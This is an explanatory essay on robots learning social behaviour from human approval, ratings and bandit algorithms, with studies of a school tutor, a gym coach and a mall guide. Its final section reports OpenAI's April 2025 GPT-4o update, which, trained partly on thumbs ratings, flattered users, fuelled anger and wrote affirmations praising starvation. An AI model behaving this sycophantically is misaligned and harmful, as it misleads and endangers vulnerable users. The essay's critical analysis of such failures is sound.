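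To choose a proposal, the robot looks up the most similar stored example of each action and multiplies its similarity by its score. A later version of the algorithm, which Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot*, set out in full, uses this formula:

expected score = (1 − average squared difference between the situations) × stored score

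Suppose the robot considers only how recently a child did something right, on a scale from 0 (long ago) to 1 (just now). The teacher once congratulated a child at 0.9 and once blocked a congratulation at 0.2. If the current value is 0.8, the closest example is the one at 0.9. The squared difference is 0.01, so the expected score is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and the robot proposes a congratulation. At 0.3, the closest example is the blocked one, so the expected score is −0.99 and the robot doesn't propose a congratulation. Because the description includes the time since an event, the robot can learn when to act as well as what to do.

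A real description contains many numbers, and two moments almost never match on all of them. So the teacher also taps the things on the screen that mattered to her choice, and the robot ignores the rest when it uses that example later. For instance, if she moved a mouse towards some wheat, the eagle's energy doesn't need to match.

If the robot wrongly learns to avoid a harmless action, the teacher can pick that action herself, which gives the robot a positive example to offset the wrong one. STAR's trainer in the Tetris experiment couldn't do this.

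### A tutor for a game about food webs

Senft and colleagues tried SPARC in two primary schools in Plymouth, UK, with 75 children aged 8 to 10. Earlier tests had used a simulated world or a second robot in the child's place. Each child sat across a large touchscreen from NAO, a small humanoid robot, and played a game about food webs. The child moved ten animals so that they could eat plants or each other, and a round ended when three animals ran out of energy.

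The robot could choose from 655 actions, such as moving an animal close to its food as a hint, encouraging the child or repeating a rule. It based the choice on 210 numbers, including each animal's energy and the time since the child last touched something.

The children formed three groups of 25. In the passive group, the robot explained the game and then gave no help. In the supervised group, it learned through SPARC. In the autonomous group, it used the finished policy without anyone approving its actions. The same psychology PhD student taught the robot throughout. She didn't know how the algorithm worked or what the researchers expected to find, though she later became one of the paper's authors. Training took a little over three hours in total.

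### Proposals that the teacher kept rejecting

The teacher did not accept more proposals as the robot learned, although Senft and colleagues had expected her to. The numbers of accepted proposals, rejected proposals and actions she started herself stayed roughly level from the first child to the 25th. A child's place in the order explained 2% of the variation in acceptances and 9% of the variation in rejections, and with 25 children either figure could be due to chance.

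The researchers print a log of one minute with the 23rd child, when the robot had almost finished training. The robot made eight proposals in that minute. The teacher accepted two, replaced two with hints about which animal eats what, and told the robot to wait on the other four. One minute can't represent the whole study, but in this one she had to judge a proposal every seven or eight seconds while also following the game. Some of her corrections were subtle. When the robot proposed to congratulate the child, she made it wait, then chose a congratulation herself a second and a half later, after the child had fed another animal.

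Her diary helps explain the flat acceptance rate. In the third session she wrote that she was dismissing proposals "more than I actually want to" and cancelling everything to keep inappropriate ones from getting through. From about the 12th session she let the robot do more, but in the 13th she noticed she had been skipping good proposals out of habit. Late in the training she still tended to turn down proposals she considered valid. Senft and colleagues attribute this mainly to the robot proposing actions too often.

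Proposals went ahead unless the teacher stopped them, which probably made this worse. A teacher who can't keep up has to either let everything through or block everything, and with a child in front of her she will sensibly block. But each block stores a −1, so the robot learns to avoid actions that may have been good. A rejection in this study is therefore poor evidence that the action was unacceptable.

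The teacher still reported that her work got easier, and she could sometimes type notes on a laptop while watching the tablet. She was accepting no more proposals than before, so practice with the controls is more likely to have made her work easier than any improvement in the robot. SPARC was originally meant to reduce the operator's load by making the robot more independent, and it failed on this measure.

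### How closely the robot matched its teacher

When it ran alone, the robot used the same kinds of action as the teacher. Of the seven kinds, both never used one and hardly ever used another. To compare the other five, Senft and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a difference between the two robots than no difference. They treat values above 3 as good evidence of a difference, values below 1/3 as good evidence of no difference, and values in between as inconclusive.

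| Kind of action | Difference in how often | Difference in timing |
|---|---|---|
| Congratulation | 37.8 | 0.20 |
| Encouragement | 51,000 | 0.21 |
| Drawing attention to something | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Reminder of the rules | 1,600 | 0.13 |
| Moving an animal close to its food | 21.7 | 0.15 |

Timing here means the time since the child last fed an animal. The robot had learned, for example, to congratulate soon after a feeding, as the teacher did. But it performed four of the five kinds of action at clearly different rates from hers. The researchers suggest this is because an algorithm based on similar examples reuses some of them far more than others. *LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021), which draws a general design method from this study and a later one, describes the robot's and teacher's rates as similar, which doesn't fit the original tests.

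The difference affects acceptability. Well-timed encouragement is pleasant, but a child who hears it much more or less often than a good teacher would give it may find the robot tiresome or cold.

The children learned about equally well in all three groups. Tests before and after the game showed that they had gained 12% of the knowledge they lacked with the passive robot, 11% with the supervised one and 14% with the autonomous one, differences small enough to be chance. During the game, children discovered more of the correct links between animals and food with either active robot than with the passive one, and the two active robots did equally well. Children also kept their animals alive longer with the supervised robot than with the passive one, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether the autonomous robot had this effect too.

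Unlike most of the other cases, this study has a reference level, because a person made the final decision on everything the supervised robot did. It also tested the autonomous robot with children who had taken no part in its training. The autonomous robot reproduced much of one teacher's conduct and helped children to explore the game. However, nobody rated either robot's behaviour, so the results can't show whether the children, their parents or other teachers would have found the autonomous robot's remarks appropriate.

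The passive robot is also a weak baseline. Senft and colleagues accept that a handwritten policy, or even a random one, might have done as well as the learned one. A fourth group, with a robot that encouraged children at random moments, would have shown how much of the benefit came from the teacher's judgement and how much from having a talkative robot.

### A running coach with a separate learner for tone

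Winkle and colleagues tested the method in a university gym and compared the learned policy with a hand-written one. Pepper, the robot from the MannersDB scenes, stood beside a treadmill and led people through Couch to 5km, a nine-week programme from the UK's National Health Service. The programme has three sessions a week and builds up from short runs and walks to 30 minutes of continuous running. It fixes when to run and walk, so the robot had to learn everything else a coach does, such as praising, joking, asking how the runner feels and saying when to slow down.

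A fitness instructor helped design the robot over six sessions and then taught it. He and the researchers described each action by its type and its style, which could be positive, challenging, sympathetic or neutral. For instance, a positive social remark was a joke, and a challenging one was a push to keep going. The robot had one learner for the type and another for the style, both using the nearest-example method. The style learner also set the tone in which the robot announced the next run or walk.

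This split lets the robot learn two lessons from one example. If the instructor picks a sympathetic "slow down" for a tired runner, the style learner can also use that example when the robot announces the next run, although the two actions have nothing else in common. Without the split, the robot would need separate examples of sympathy for every type of action.

The learners had about 20 inputs, including heart rate, speed compared with the runner's average, and answers to a personality questionnaire. Two of the inputs were facial movements, but the researchers had to drop them as the runners got faster, probably because vibrations from the treadmill blurred the camera image. A coach that relied on facial expressions for feedback, as one version of the robot waiter did, would have lost that feedback when the exercise became hard.

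### Rules that the instructor couldn't write

For comparison, the same instructor helped to write a set of fixed rules for the robot. He left out jokes and the instruction to speed up, because he couldn't say in general when either was appropriate. A badly timed joke could spoil a session, and telling the wrong person to run faster could be dangerous. Yet he used both while supervising the robot, when he could see the runner. This is the best evidence in either study for teaching by approval, because an expert applied a social judgement that he couldn't put into a rule.

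Ten people aged 26 to 60 took part and nine finished. They first alternated between the supervised robot and the one with fixed rules, then trained only with the supervised one for 9 to 13 sessions. The robot then coached without supervision, and the researchers didn't tell the runners. Winkle and colleagues first counted 28 of these autonomous sessions, but *LEADOR* gives 32, after 151 sessions of teaching.

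The mix of actions in the autonomous sessions looked very similar to the mix under supervision, although the researchers show this in a chart and don't test it. Winkle (2020), in *Expert-Informed Design and Automation of Persuasive, Socially Assistive Robots*, calls the autonomous behaviour "generally comparable". The robot's actions also differed significantly between two runners who the instructor thought needed different support, whereas under the fixed rules both received almost the same coaching.

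Programmers set how often the coach spoke, the most basic part of its manners, by hand instead of having the robot learn it. The robot produced a suggestion every time it received new data, twice a second, but during supervision the software passed on at most one every 10 seconds. For the autonomous sessions, the researchers lengthened the gap to 30 seconds, which matched the robot with fixed rules.

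Winkle and colleagues suspect that the cause was the simple algorithm and the lack of any way to record "do nothing" as a good choice. An instructor who watches a runner in silence for a minute is choosing not to act, but this system stored examples only when an action or a proposal occurred. The school robot's excessive proposals and mismatched frequencies are consistent with the same weakness, and both robots learned which action to take better than they learned whether to act.

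### What the runners thought

The runners commented favourably on the trained robot. One said it gave more accurate feedback, such as telling them to slow down when they were really tired, and another found its encouragement well timed. UWE Bristol's *World's first robotic personal trainer guides gym-goers through exercise programme* reports that runners preferred the trained robot to the one with fixed rules and performed better with it.

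This preference is weak evidence about the robot's behaviour on its own. The runners had spent most of their sessions with the trained robot while the instructor was approving its actions, and they didn't know when he had stopped, so their opinion of the robot may mostly reflect his decisions. The trained robot could also tell jokes and the other couldn't, so the runners may have preferred its greater variety rather than its judgement. Ratings after each session, from runners who didn't know whether it was autonomous or supervised, would have come much closer to measuring how acceptable the learned policy was.

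The instructor was also happy with the autonomous sessions, even though he was still rejecting many proposals at the end of the training. The teacher in the school study was also still rejecting many proposals at that stage. Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan ask whether the experts would have called those actions inappropriate afterwards if they had not been able to reject them.

One explanation is that experts with a veto use it to get the action they like best, while experts without one judge whether the action was good enough. The instructor suggested something similar when he said that the robot's suggestions might differ from his own without being wrong. In that case, a policy can already be acceptable despite a high rejection rate. Another explanation is that experts become lenient towards a robot they have spent weeks training. The instructor thought of Pepper as a colleague and grew fond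 of her early quirks. Distinguishing between these explanations would require judges who hadn't trained the robot.

*LEADOR* raises the possibility that the robot's suggestions also changed what the experts did. If a teacher accepts a congratulation she wouldn't have thought of herself, her behaviour moves towards the robot's, and the two will look more alike in a later comparison than they otherwise would have. Having the teacher operate the robot for a few sessions without suggestions would give a cleaner reference.

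### The case for control over evaluation

In *From Evaluating to Teaching*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues argue that people who teach robots should be able to control what the robot does, not just score it, partly for safety and partly because the robot learns faster. A trainer who presses a disapproval key, as in TAMER, tells the agent only that one action was wrong, while a teacher who picks an action tells it which one was right.

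If all 655 actions were equally likely to be right, naming the right one would convey about 9.4 bits of information, while a yes or no to a single proposal conveys at most 1. The real advantage is smaller because the teacher used a few kinds of action most of the time. But she also pointed out which parts of the situation mattered, something a rating can't do. Senft and colleagues add that teachers who watch a robot's proposals get to know what it can do, which helps them decide when to trust it.

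The argument is persuasive when the robot has many possible actions and the teacher knows the right one. It is weaker when people recognise bad behaviour but don't know what the robot should have done, which is often true of bystanders. Neither the school study nor the gym study included a robot that learned from ratings alone, so neither shows how much faster a robot learns when a person controls its actions.

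Control also needs a good interface and enough time. Nobody could find the right button among 655, so the school tablet showed a copy of the game and inferred the intended action from what the teacher moved. Some decisions can't wait for approval. Senft and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to brake for an obstacle, where braking late and braking needlessly are both dangerous. Even at one example per second, collecting a million would take more than 250 hours, so the method suits algorithms that learn from little data.

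RLIF, a more recent method, also learns from a person's interventions, but the robot acts first and the person steps in when it goes wrong. This takes less attention than approving every action, but the person has to react in time. A person can often stop a robot arm in time, but can't take back a robot tutor's tactless remark once a child has heard it.

Other researchers still have a person run the whole conversation. Hata (2026), in *Examining Engagement and Motivation in a Conversational Robotic Exercise Coach*, tested a coach for older adults with 10 people aged 59 and above, using a Wizard of Oz set-up so that they could talk with it naturally. SPARC could in principle turn such an operator's work into training data. However, approving freely worded replies would take longer than approving SPARC's proposals in the school and the gym, which came from a fixed menu and which a teacher could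 judge at a glance.

### The price of an expert's attention

Approval kept most errors from reaching the children, though the teacher in the school study reported that she had made a few mistakes herself. She could delete a faulty example with a button so that the robot wouldn't learn from it, but the researchers had assumed that her choices would always be right and hadn't given the robot a way to apologise to the child.

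The method also takes a lot of a professional's time. The fitness instructor supervised 151 sessions so that the robot could run 32 alone, nearly five supervised sessions for each autonomous one. If a session took about half an hour, that is about 75 hours, and he also stayed in the gym during the autonomous sessions. That much supervision is worthwhile only if the robot then works alone for much longer than it trained, or with many more people. The school study had a better ratio, with 25 children using the supervised robot and 25 using the autonomous one, but its task was shorter and simpler.

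The expert passes on one person's idea of good behaviour. Senft and colleagues say that another teacher might have produced different results, and neither study tested a second teacher. A stricter one might have taught the tutor to repeat the rules more often, and the robot would have copied that just as closely. Children with special educational needs also played with the robot, but the researchers left them out of the data, so the study can't show whether the teacher's manner suited them.

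In the gym, the instructor's knowledge of each runner partly made up for this. He noted, for example, that one runner should be challenged further and that another set off much too fast, and the robot came to behave differently with different runners as a result. But he still decided what they needed, so a runner who hated being pushed could influence the robot only if the instructor noticed.

### Silence counted as consent

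A teacher who lets a proposal pass may approve of it, have missed it, or have seen it too late. The software can't distinguish these cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in five proposals is inappropriate and the teacher misses ten proposals. About two inappropriate actions will probably reach the child. If the software scores silence the same as approval, the robot also stores them as good examples and becomes more likely to propose them again.

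Winkle and colleagues avoided the second problem by giving a score of 0 to proposals that went through unanswered. In their formula, an example with a score of 0 gives an expected score of 0 however similar the situation is, so an action that the instructor approved in a comparable situation gets a higher expected score. The robot could therefore act on the instructor's silence without learning that the action was right. The drawback is that letting good suggestions through silently is the natural way for an instructor to save effort, but it doesn't teach the robot to prefer them.

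The opposite default, in which the robot does nothing until somebody approves, would stop unseen mistakes. The school teacher also would not have had to cancel everything when she fell behind. But this default requires a press for every action, and a congratulation that arrives five seconds late loses much of its effect.

Senft and colleagues suggest that the approval process vary with the type of action, which seems the best compromise. A coach could announce the remaining time unless somebody objects, but wait for explicit approval before telling a joke or asking a tired runner to speed up. The instructor found it hard to write rules for those last two actions, and that difficulty is a good guide to which actions need explicit approval.

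Whichever default applies, the teacher, not the child or the runner, consents to the robot's actions. Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan acknowledge that neither study involved these users in designing the robot. They suggest that in some settings the user could also be the teacher, such as an older person who trains a care robot to help with daily activities at home. This would let the person most affected by the robot's behaviour make the decision, provided they have the energy to keep approving its actions.

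## A shopping-mall robot updated after each encounter

In *What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026), a robot that gave directions in a shopping mall adjusted its way of speaking after every encounter, so each visitor's reaction affected how it treated the next. Such a robot meets hundreds of strangers, most of them only once, and no visitor stays long enough to train it to their own taste. A professional also can't spend weeks approving everything it says, as the fitness instructor did in the gym.

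The robot, Sota, is 28 centimetres tall and looks like a child. It stood beside the floor maps on two floors of a Japanese mall for 12 days, about eight hours a day, and had over 1,400 encounters with the public. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family wrote its replies, which were mostly directions and small talk.

The robot could choose from six speaking styles, which combined three speeds with concise or detailed answers. The fast voice spoke at twice the speed of the slow one. The software prompted the language model to give only the key points in concise answers and to add examples and extra explanation in detailed ones. The researchers had tried all six styles and agreed that they were natural and safe. This protected visitors from truly rude behaviour, but it also limited how much their feedback could improve the robot's behaviour.

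### Three definitions of success

Song and colleagues ran the learning three times, each time with a different definition of a successful encounter:

- High rating: the visitor rated their satisfaction at 6 or 7 out of 7 on a tablet.
- Polite close: the conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye.
- Two turns: after the robot's greeting, the visitor spoke, the robot answered and the visitor spoke again.

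Visitors judged success only in the run that used ratings. In the other two runs, three of the authors watched the robot's camera feed and each pressed "Success" or "Failure" when an encounter ended. The robot immediately received the majority verdict and could use it in the next encounter.

The researchers counted only ratings of 6 or higher as successes because visitors in their earlier studies had rated robots generously, and counting a 5 would have made most encounters successful. The drawback is that a 5 counts the same as a 1. A style that half the visitors rated 7 and the other half rated 1 would have a 50% success rate, while one that everybody rated 5 would have a success rate of zero.

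None of the three definitions measures social acceptability directly. A rating records the satisfaction of the person who used the robot but leaves out the people waiting behind them for the map. Whether an encounter ends politely depends on the visitor's manners as well as the robot's behaviour. The two-turn rule rewards engagement, but visitors may engage for reasons other than liking the robot's behaviour, just as people in the museum may have stayed for other reasons.

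*What Drives You to Interact?* (Koike, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025), an earlier two-day study of a Sota robot in a mall, shows how the last two definitions can misjudge an encounter. The researchers describe a couple who asked where the pet supply store was, listened to the directions, pointed that way and left. They count this as an ideal interaction, but the couple spoke to the robot only once and didn't say goodbye, so the encounter would fail both the two-turn test and the polite-close test. A visitor who had to repeat a question because the robot gave the wrong answer could pass the two-turn test.

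### How Thompson sampling picks a style

The robot had to learn which style worked best while serving visitors, so trying a poor style meant serving some of them less well. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown odds. The museum guide handled a similar problem by adding a bonus to actions it had rarely tried. Song and colleagues used Thompson sampling, a 1933 method that explores by making random draws.

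For each style, the software keeps two numbers, which both start at 1. A success adds 1 to the first and a failure adds 1 to the second. The two numbers define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is. The starting curve, Beta(1,1), is flat, so every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of both, and the curve gets narrower as results accumulate.

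At the start of each encounter, the software draws a random success rate from each style's curve and uses the style with the highest rate. This is usually a style with a good record, but a style with few trials has a wide curve, so it can still be chosen.

The researchers planned to try every style five times before sampling began. In the polite-close run, normal-concise speech succeeded in four of its first five trials, which gave it a Beta(5,2) distribution with a mean of 0.71. Slow-detailed speech failed all five, which gave it a Beta(1,6) distribution with a mean of 0.14. With these distributions, slow-detailed speech has a 1 in 132 chance of getting a higher draw than normal-concise speech, and to be chosen it must also get a higher draw than the other four styles.

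Slow-detailed speech became slightly more likely to be chosen as the leading styles proved less successful than they had first seemed. Once their success rates settled around 0.4, a draw from Beta(1,6) would have exceeded that level about 5% of the time. But the robot tried slow-detailed speech only four more times in the next 450 encounters. All four trials failed, which cut the chance of exceeding 0.4 to about 0.6%.

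### The style each reward favoured

The three runs ended with different favourites:

| Style | High rating | Polite close | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 18 of 44 (41%) | 32 of 96 (33%) | 118 of 198 (60%) |
| Slow, detailed | 19 of 39 (49%) | 0 of 9 (0%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Normal, concise | 62 of 98 (63%) | 58 of 148 (39%) | 55 of 99 (56%) |
| Normal, detailed | 146 of 240 (61%) | 38 of 105 (36%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
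| Fast, concise | 6 of 16 (38%) | 44 of 114 (39%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Fast, detailed | 24 of 43 (56%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 70 of 117 (60%) |

When the robot learned from ratings, it used normal-detailed speech half the time, although normal-concise speech had a slightly higher success rate late in the run. In the polite-close run, it used normal-concise speech most. In the two-turn run, it mainly alternated between slow-concise and fast-detailed speech, which differ in both speed and length.

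Song and colleagues offer plausible reasons for these results, though they suggested them after seeing the data. A normal pace is familiar, so people rate it well. Concise answers let people finish their business and say goodbye, while detailed ones prolong the conversation. A slow voice may encourage visitors to ask more, and a fast, detailed one may give them more to respond to. The explanation for polite closes doesn't fit normal-detailed speech, which did nearly as well as normal-concise speech.

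Many of the differences are also too small to show which behaviour was best. In the polite-close run, normal-concise speech scored 39.2% and fast-concise speech 38.6%, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −11 to +13 percentage points. A second run with the same reward might have favoured a different behaviour. Song and colleagues ran each reward only once, and they ran two rewards at a time on different floors, so the runs also differed in their visitors.

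The title's general claim is still right, because the algorithm can only learn what its measure of success captures. A rule that counts the couple looking for pet supplies as a failure will make the robot less likely to repeat whatever it did for them. But the study is weak evidence about which style each reward favours.

### Groups, crowds and visitors' motives

Song and colleagues went through the videos and recorded whether each visitor was alone, whether bystanders were near, whether the visitor asked for directions and why they had approached. For the reasons, they used four motives from Koike and colleagues:

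- Function: the visitor wants directions. In the earlier study, 28% of groups had this motive.
- Experiment: the visitor tests what the robot can do, for instance by asking it where their boss is (29%).
- Curiosity: the visitor is interested in the robot itself, and often watches without speaking (37%).
- Education: the visitor wants somebody else to benefit, such as a parent who teaches a child to greet the robot (12%).

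Some groups had more than one motive, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

The researchers then used regressions to estimate how these circumstances changed each style's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). They report that lone visitors gave lower ratings than groups, but the odds ratio for this, 0.21, applies only to slow-concise speech, the style against which the regression compares the others. For that style, lone visitors had about a fifth of the odds of giving a high rating that groups had. For normal-detailed speech, the ratio has to be multiplied by 7.03, which gives about 1.5, so lone visitors were, if anything, more likely than groups to rate that style highly.

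The results for education also need careful interpretation. The odds ratios for normal-concise, normal-detailed and fast-detailed speech are as high as 14 to 18 mainly because slow-concise speech did so badly with education-minded visitors. Their odds of rating it highly were about an eighth of those of direction-seekers. For the other three styles, their odds were only about twice those of direction-seekers.

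Bystanders mattered most for the two-turn reward. With a crowd nearby, the odds of a second turn fell to about a quarter of their usual level for normal-detailed speech and to about a third for fast-concise speech. Education-minded visitors were relatively likely to keep talking when the robot used slow-detailed or fast-concise speech. The only significant result for polite closes was that normal-concise speech did better with lone visitors.

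Song and colleagues advise operators to choose styles by context, such as normal-detailed speech for lone visitors if the aim is satisfaction. Operators should be cautious about this advice, because only ten of the 114 terms in the three regressions passed the usual 5% threshold, and about six could have passed by chance. The visitors' motives are also uncertain, since agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.53 when several people coded the same visitors. The regressions for ratings and turns cover 870 and 892 encounters, far more than the learning runs, so they must include other encounters, possibly from different kinds of day.

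A robot that learned a separate style for each context would also need much more data. Six styles across all combinations of the four circumstances make 192 cases, or about two and a half encounters per case in a run of 480. The robot picks its style at the start, before the visitor has asked for anything, though some clues are available by then. Koike and colleagues found that people looking for directions often came from the mall map, while adults pointed the robot out to their children before approaching.

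### Learning against random choice

As a comparison group, Song and colleagues report in an appendix 450 encounters in which the robot chose its style at random. They scored these encounters by all three definitions, and the totals are almost the same as with learning:

| Definition of success | With learning | With random choice |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | 275 of 480 (57.3%) | 261 of 450 (58.0%) |
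| Polite close | 172 of 480 (35.8%) | 166 of 450 (36.9%) |
| Two turns | 266 of 467 (57.0%) | 260 of 450 (57.8%) |

The learning condition scored about one point lower than the random condition on every measure. The researchers had collected the random data mainly on holidays and most of the learning data on weekdays. They concluded that the visitors differed too much to compare the conditions fairly, so they left the comparison out of their main results.

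The comparison therefore doesn't show whether learning helped. If holiday visitors are more relaxed and rate more generously, random choice might have earned only 50% high ratings on weekdays, and learning would have raised that share by 7 points. If weekday visitors are more generous, random choice might have earned 62%, and learning would have lowered the share by 5 points. Even if the holiday had no effect on ratings, chance alone could produce a difference of about 6 points in either direction.

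The first trials in each run used a small, evenly spread sample of styles. Comparing them with later trials in the same run largely avoids the difference between weekdays and holidays. In the polite-close run, 13 of the first 30 encounters succeeded (43%), compared with 159 of the next 450 (35%). In the two-turn run, 13 of the first 19 trials succeeded (68%), compared with 56% afterwards. These samples are far too small to show that the robot got worse, but they show no sign that it improved.

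The random encounters also cast doubt on the favourites from the learning runs:

| Style | Trials | High rating | Polite close | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 74 | 42% | 27% | 41% |
| Slow, detailed | 72 | 40% | 29% | 51% |
| Normal, concise | 78 | 63% | 24% | 47% |
| Normal, detailed | 76 | 57% | 43% | 64% |
| Fast, concise | 76 | 74% | 50% | 67% |
| Fast, detailed | 74 | 72% | 47% | 76% |

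The two fast styles did best by all three definitions. Normal-concise speech, the favourite in the polite-close run, had the lowest rate of polite closes. Slow-concise speech, which the robot used most in the two-turn run, was the least likely to get a second turn. Holiday visitors may have preferred a brisker robot. If their preferences differ that much from weekday visitors' preferences, a style learned on weekdays could be a poor choice at weekends.

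Fast speech might also have helped with a common fault. In Koike and colleagues' study, 163 groups started a conversation, and the robot and visitor talked over each other or mistimed their replies in 81 cases. A robot that finishes its sentences sooner leaves less time for this to happen. Nobody tested this explanation. If it is correct, making the robot stop when somebody starts speaking might also help, but the algorithm couldn't make that change.

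### Styles abandoned after a few trials

Encounters using slow-detailed speech ended politely in 0 of 9 trials with learning and in 21 of 72 with random choice. If the style's true success rate was 29%, as in the random encounters, it had about an 18% chance of failing its first five trials. Bad luck is a reasonable explanation for those early failures, after which the algorithm rarely chose the style again.

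Bad luck is a less likely explanation for the results with fast-detailed speech. With this style, 0 of 8 encounters ended politely under learning, compared with 35 of 74 under random choice. If the true rate were 47%, the probability of eight failures out of eight would be about 0.6%, so something else probably differed too, such as the visitors. The random encounters also weaken the argument that detailed answers prevent a polite ending, because 40% of those with detailed styles ended politely, compared with 34% of those with concise styles.

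How well a style did in its first few trials closely matched how often the robot chose it later. In the polite-close run, the style with four early successes had the most trials by the end, the three styles with three early successes came next, and the two with none came last. The two-turn run followed the same pattern, although missing data had left most styles with only three first trials. Song and colleagues think the missing trials made little difference. They may be right, since good styles should do well both early and late, but the same pattern would appear if the robot had settled on its preferred styles after only a few trials.

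*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) explains why such errors persist. An option with unlucky early results gets few further trials, so its average stays too low, whereas one with lucky early results gets more trials, which bring its average back towards the true rate.

A small example, based on one of theirs, shows the effect. Options A and B both succeed half the time. Each gets one trial, and the better one gets a third, with ties going to A:

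- If A succeeds at first (probability 1/2), it gets the third trial and ends with an average of 0.75.
- If both fail (1/4), A gets the third trial and ends with an average of 0.25.
- If A fails and B succeeds (1/4), A gets no further trial and stays at 0.

A's expected average is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.44, below its true rate of 0.5. Nie and colleagues prove that any option's average tends to be too low under many such rules, including Thompson sampling.

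The average for the option that looks best at the end can instead be too high. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) point out in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that picking an option for its high average favours options that were lucky. This also applies to the random encounters, where 74% of ratings for fast-concise speech were high, compared with 58% for the average style. A robot that always spoke this way would probably do better than the average style by less than 16 percentage points, even with the same kind of visitors.

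Thompson sampling also makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the options differ. Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, simulated experiments with two options. When the options were equally good, a standard test wrongly found a difference in as many as 13% of experiments, against 5% when participants were assigned evenly. When the true rates were 45% and 55%, the test detected the difference 56% of the time, against 80% under even assignment. Simulations in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) again showed biased estimates, too many false positives and often less power.

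Simple methods can keep an algorithm trying every option. Li, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward*, compare several for experiments with two options. One, probability clipping, guarantees every option a minimum chance of selection. If each style in the mall had kept at least a 5% chance, slow-detailed speech would have had about 22 trials, rather than four, after the first five. Li and colleagues' own method draws a success rate for each option and chooses between them at random if the draws are close. Otherwise, it uses Thompson sampling. The random choices do little harm because choosing the worse of two similar options loses little reward.

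Each extra trial of a style that really is bad means another visitor has to put up with it. This does little harm with the mall's six styles, which the researchers had already checked. It would do much more harm if one of the styles involved interrupting or following people, and a designer should probably remove such a style before the learning starts.

### A comparison that would settle it

The simplest remedy for the holiday problem is to toss a coin at the start of every encounter. On heads the robot uses the style that Thompson sampling picks, and on tails it uses a random one. Both groups then contain about the same mix of weekdays, holidays, floors and visitors. The researchers would withhold the results of the random-style encounters from the learning algorithm, to keep the groups separate, and score every encounter by all three definitions.

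The comparison would also need more visitors. An 80% chance of detecting a rise of 5 percentage points in the share of high ratings requires about 1,500 encounters per group, or 3,000 in total, roughly twice as many as in all three learning runs combined. With groups the size of Song and colleagues', the rise would have to be about 9 points for the same chance of detection. Training several independent learners on each reward would show whether the same reward leads to the same style each time.

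Alternating whole days is less exact but easier for a busy shop. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) alternated three conditions over 12 days in a bedding store: no robot, a Sota robot at the entrance, and the robot on a display stand with a sample pillow. They spread the conditions across weekdays and weekends, and none ran mainly on holidays. Each condition had only four days, however, so one unusual day would make up a quarter of it.

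The bedding store results also show why it helps to record several outcomes. The share of passers-by who stopped rose from 0.73% without the robot to 1.50% with it and 2.48% with the stand. Of those who stopped, the share who entered the store fell from 32% without the robot to 20% with it and 9% with the stand, and the share who bought something fell from 11.6% to 5.5% and 2.6%. Purchases per passer-by didn't change significantly, and the robot attracted many more people, including children on their own, so it didn't necessarily drive buyers away. If the robot had learned only from how many people stopped, the stand would have appeared to be a clear success.

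In interviews, Song and colleagues learned that sales staff had held back because they didn't want to interrupt customers who were talking to the robot. The robot had changed the behaviour of people who weren't using it, and scores from its own conversations would have missed this. A final test in the mall should therefore turn off learning and compare the learned style with styles chosen at random and by a person. It should also ask bystanders and shop staff, as well as new visitors, whether the robot's way of speaking suits the place.

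## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and users' thumbs ratings

Visitors' ratings could change only how fast the mall robot spoke and how much detail it gave, so they couldn't teach it to give harmful advice. Ratings could teach a chatbot to do so, because it writes its own replies. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' ratings. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

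OpenAI explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It spent the weekend watching how people used the new version and what they said about it. By Sunday the model's flattery was clearly a problem, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce it quickly. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

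OpenAI reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case that Bloomberg reported, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry. ChatGPT wrote them as asked, but the user's doctor or family would have been appalled.

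### How the ratings entered the training

OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. In its first account, OpenAI described such ratings as an established part of its training, so presumably only the additional signal was new.

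An extra signal can change which reply wins even if it seems harmless when tested alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while users' ratings give the frank reply 0.6 and the flattering one 0.8. If ratings make up a fifth of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.68 to 0.64. Now suppose the update includes a second change that scores the two replies as the ratings do and also makes up a fifth of the total. The frank reply still wins with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply wins by 0.68 to 0.66.

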